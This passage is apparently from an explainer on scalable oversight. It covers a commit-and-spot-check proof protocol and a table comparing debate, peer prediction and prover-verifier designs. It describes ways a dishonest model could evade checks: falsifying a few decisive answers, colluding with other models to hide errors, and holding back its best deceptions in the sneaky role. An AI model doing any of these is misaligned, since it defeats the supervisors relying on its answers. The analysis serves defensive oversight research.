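1. The model writes down the lawyer's answer for every clause.
2. It sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents it from changing the list later.
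3. It proves to a checking program that a list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed result.
4. The program picks 200 clauses at random. The model reveals its answers for them, and the lawyer judges the same clauses. A single mismatch is enough to reject the claim.

If more than 1% of the listed answers are false, the chance that all 200 clauses match is below 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 600 clauses, this bound falls to about 0.2%. If 1% or fewer are false, the result is still right.

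The supervisor needs no second model, so the method doesn't depend on an equally capable and honest opponent. The guarantee holds against any dishonest model with realistic computing power, and a slower version of the method extends it to models with unlimited computing power.

The supervisor instead needs a robust task, meaning one whose result still holds when a small share of the judgements are wrong. No proof of this kind can cover every task that relies on human judgement. If the result depends on every answer being right, the supervisor has to check them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest asking several people the same question to make a task more robust, but this doesn't help when one flaw is decisive. If three lawyers judge each of 10,000 clauses and one clause is unacceptable, a model claiming that all are acceptable has to falsify only two of the 30,000 answers. Random checks would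 almost certainly miss those two, but an opponent in a debate could point to the bad clause.

They also give a protocol for tasks that aren't robust but draw on a source that can be written as a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so comparing the model's version with the source at one random point almost always exposes a lie. A database can be put into this form, but there is no known way to do the same for human judgement.

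Both protocols also require the supervisor to have a description of the task as a series of steps and judgements. People can describe how to review clauses this way, but not how to write a good research plan. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave tasks like the second as an open problem, and they have not yet run any experiments.

### How the incentives compare

| Design | What earns reward | Who can expose a lie | What the judge must be able to check | Tests so far |
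|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Winning the verdict | The opponent, who gains by it | The step where the dispute ends | Human judges; training with model judges |
| Disagreement resolution | Nothing yet | The other consultant, who gains nothing | The reasoning behind an agreed answer | Prompted models only |
| ColMAD | Nothing yet; the proposal is to reward added information | The other model, who gains nothing | The quotations and tests in the transcript | Prompted models only |
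| Peer prediction | Making other models' answers easier to predict | Nobody directly, but a lie scores badly among honest peers | Nothing; a weak model calculates the score | Training, without people |
| Prover-verifier game | Convincing the verifier, of a right or a wrong answer depending on the role | The verifier alone | One complete solution | Training; people checked solutions |
| Proof without debate | Nothing specified; the proof has to pass | Random checks | A small sample of judgements | None |

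Collusion would defeat disagreement resolution, ColMAD and peer prediction as well as debate. A prover-verifier game also has a less obvious weakness: it relies on the model trying its hardest in the sneaky role. If the model held back its most effective deceptions, the verifier would never learn to recognise them.

Random checks avoid this problem but miss rare errors, which a critic is good at finding. A supervisor reviewing contracts could use a critic to look for a single bad clause and random checks to catch two models that had agreed to hide widespread errors.
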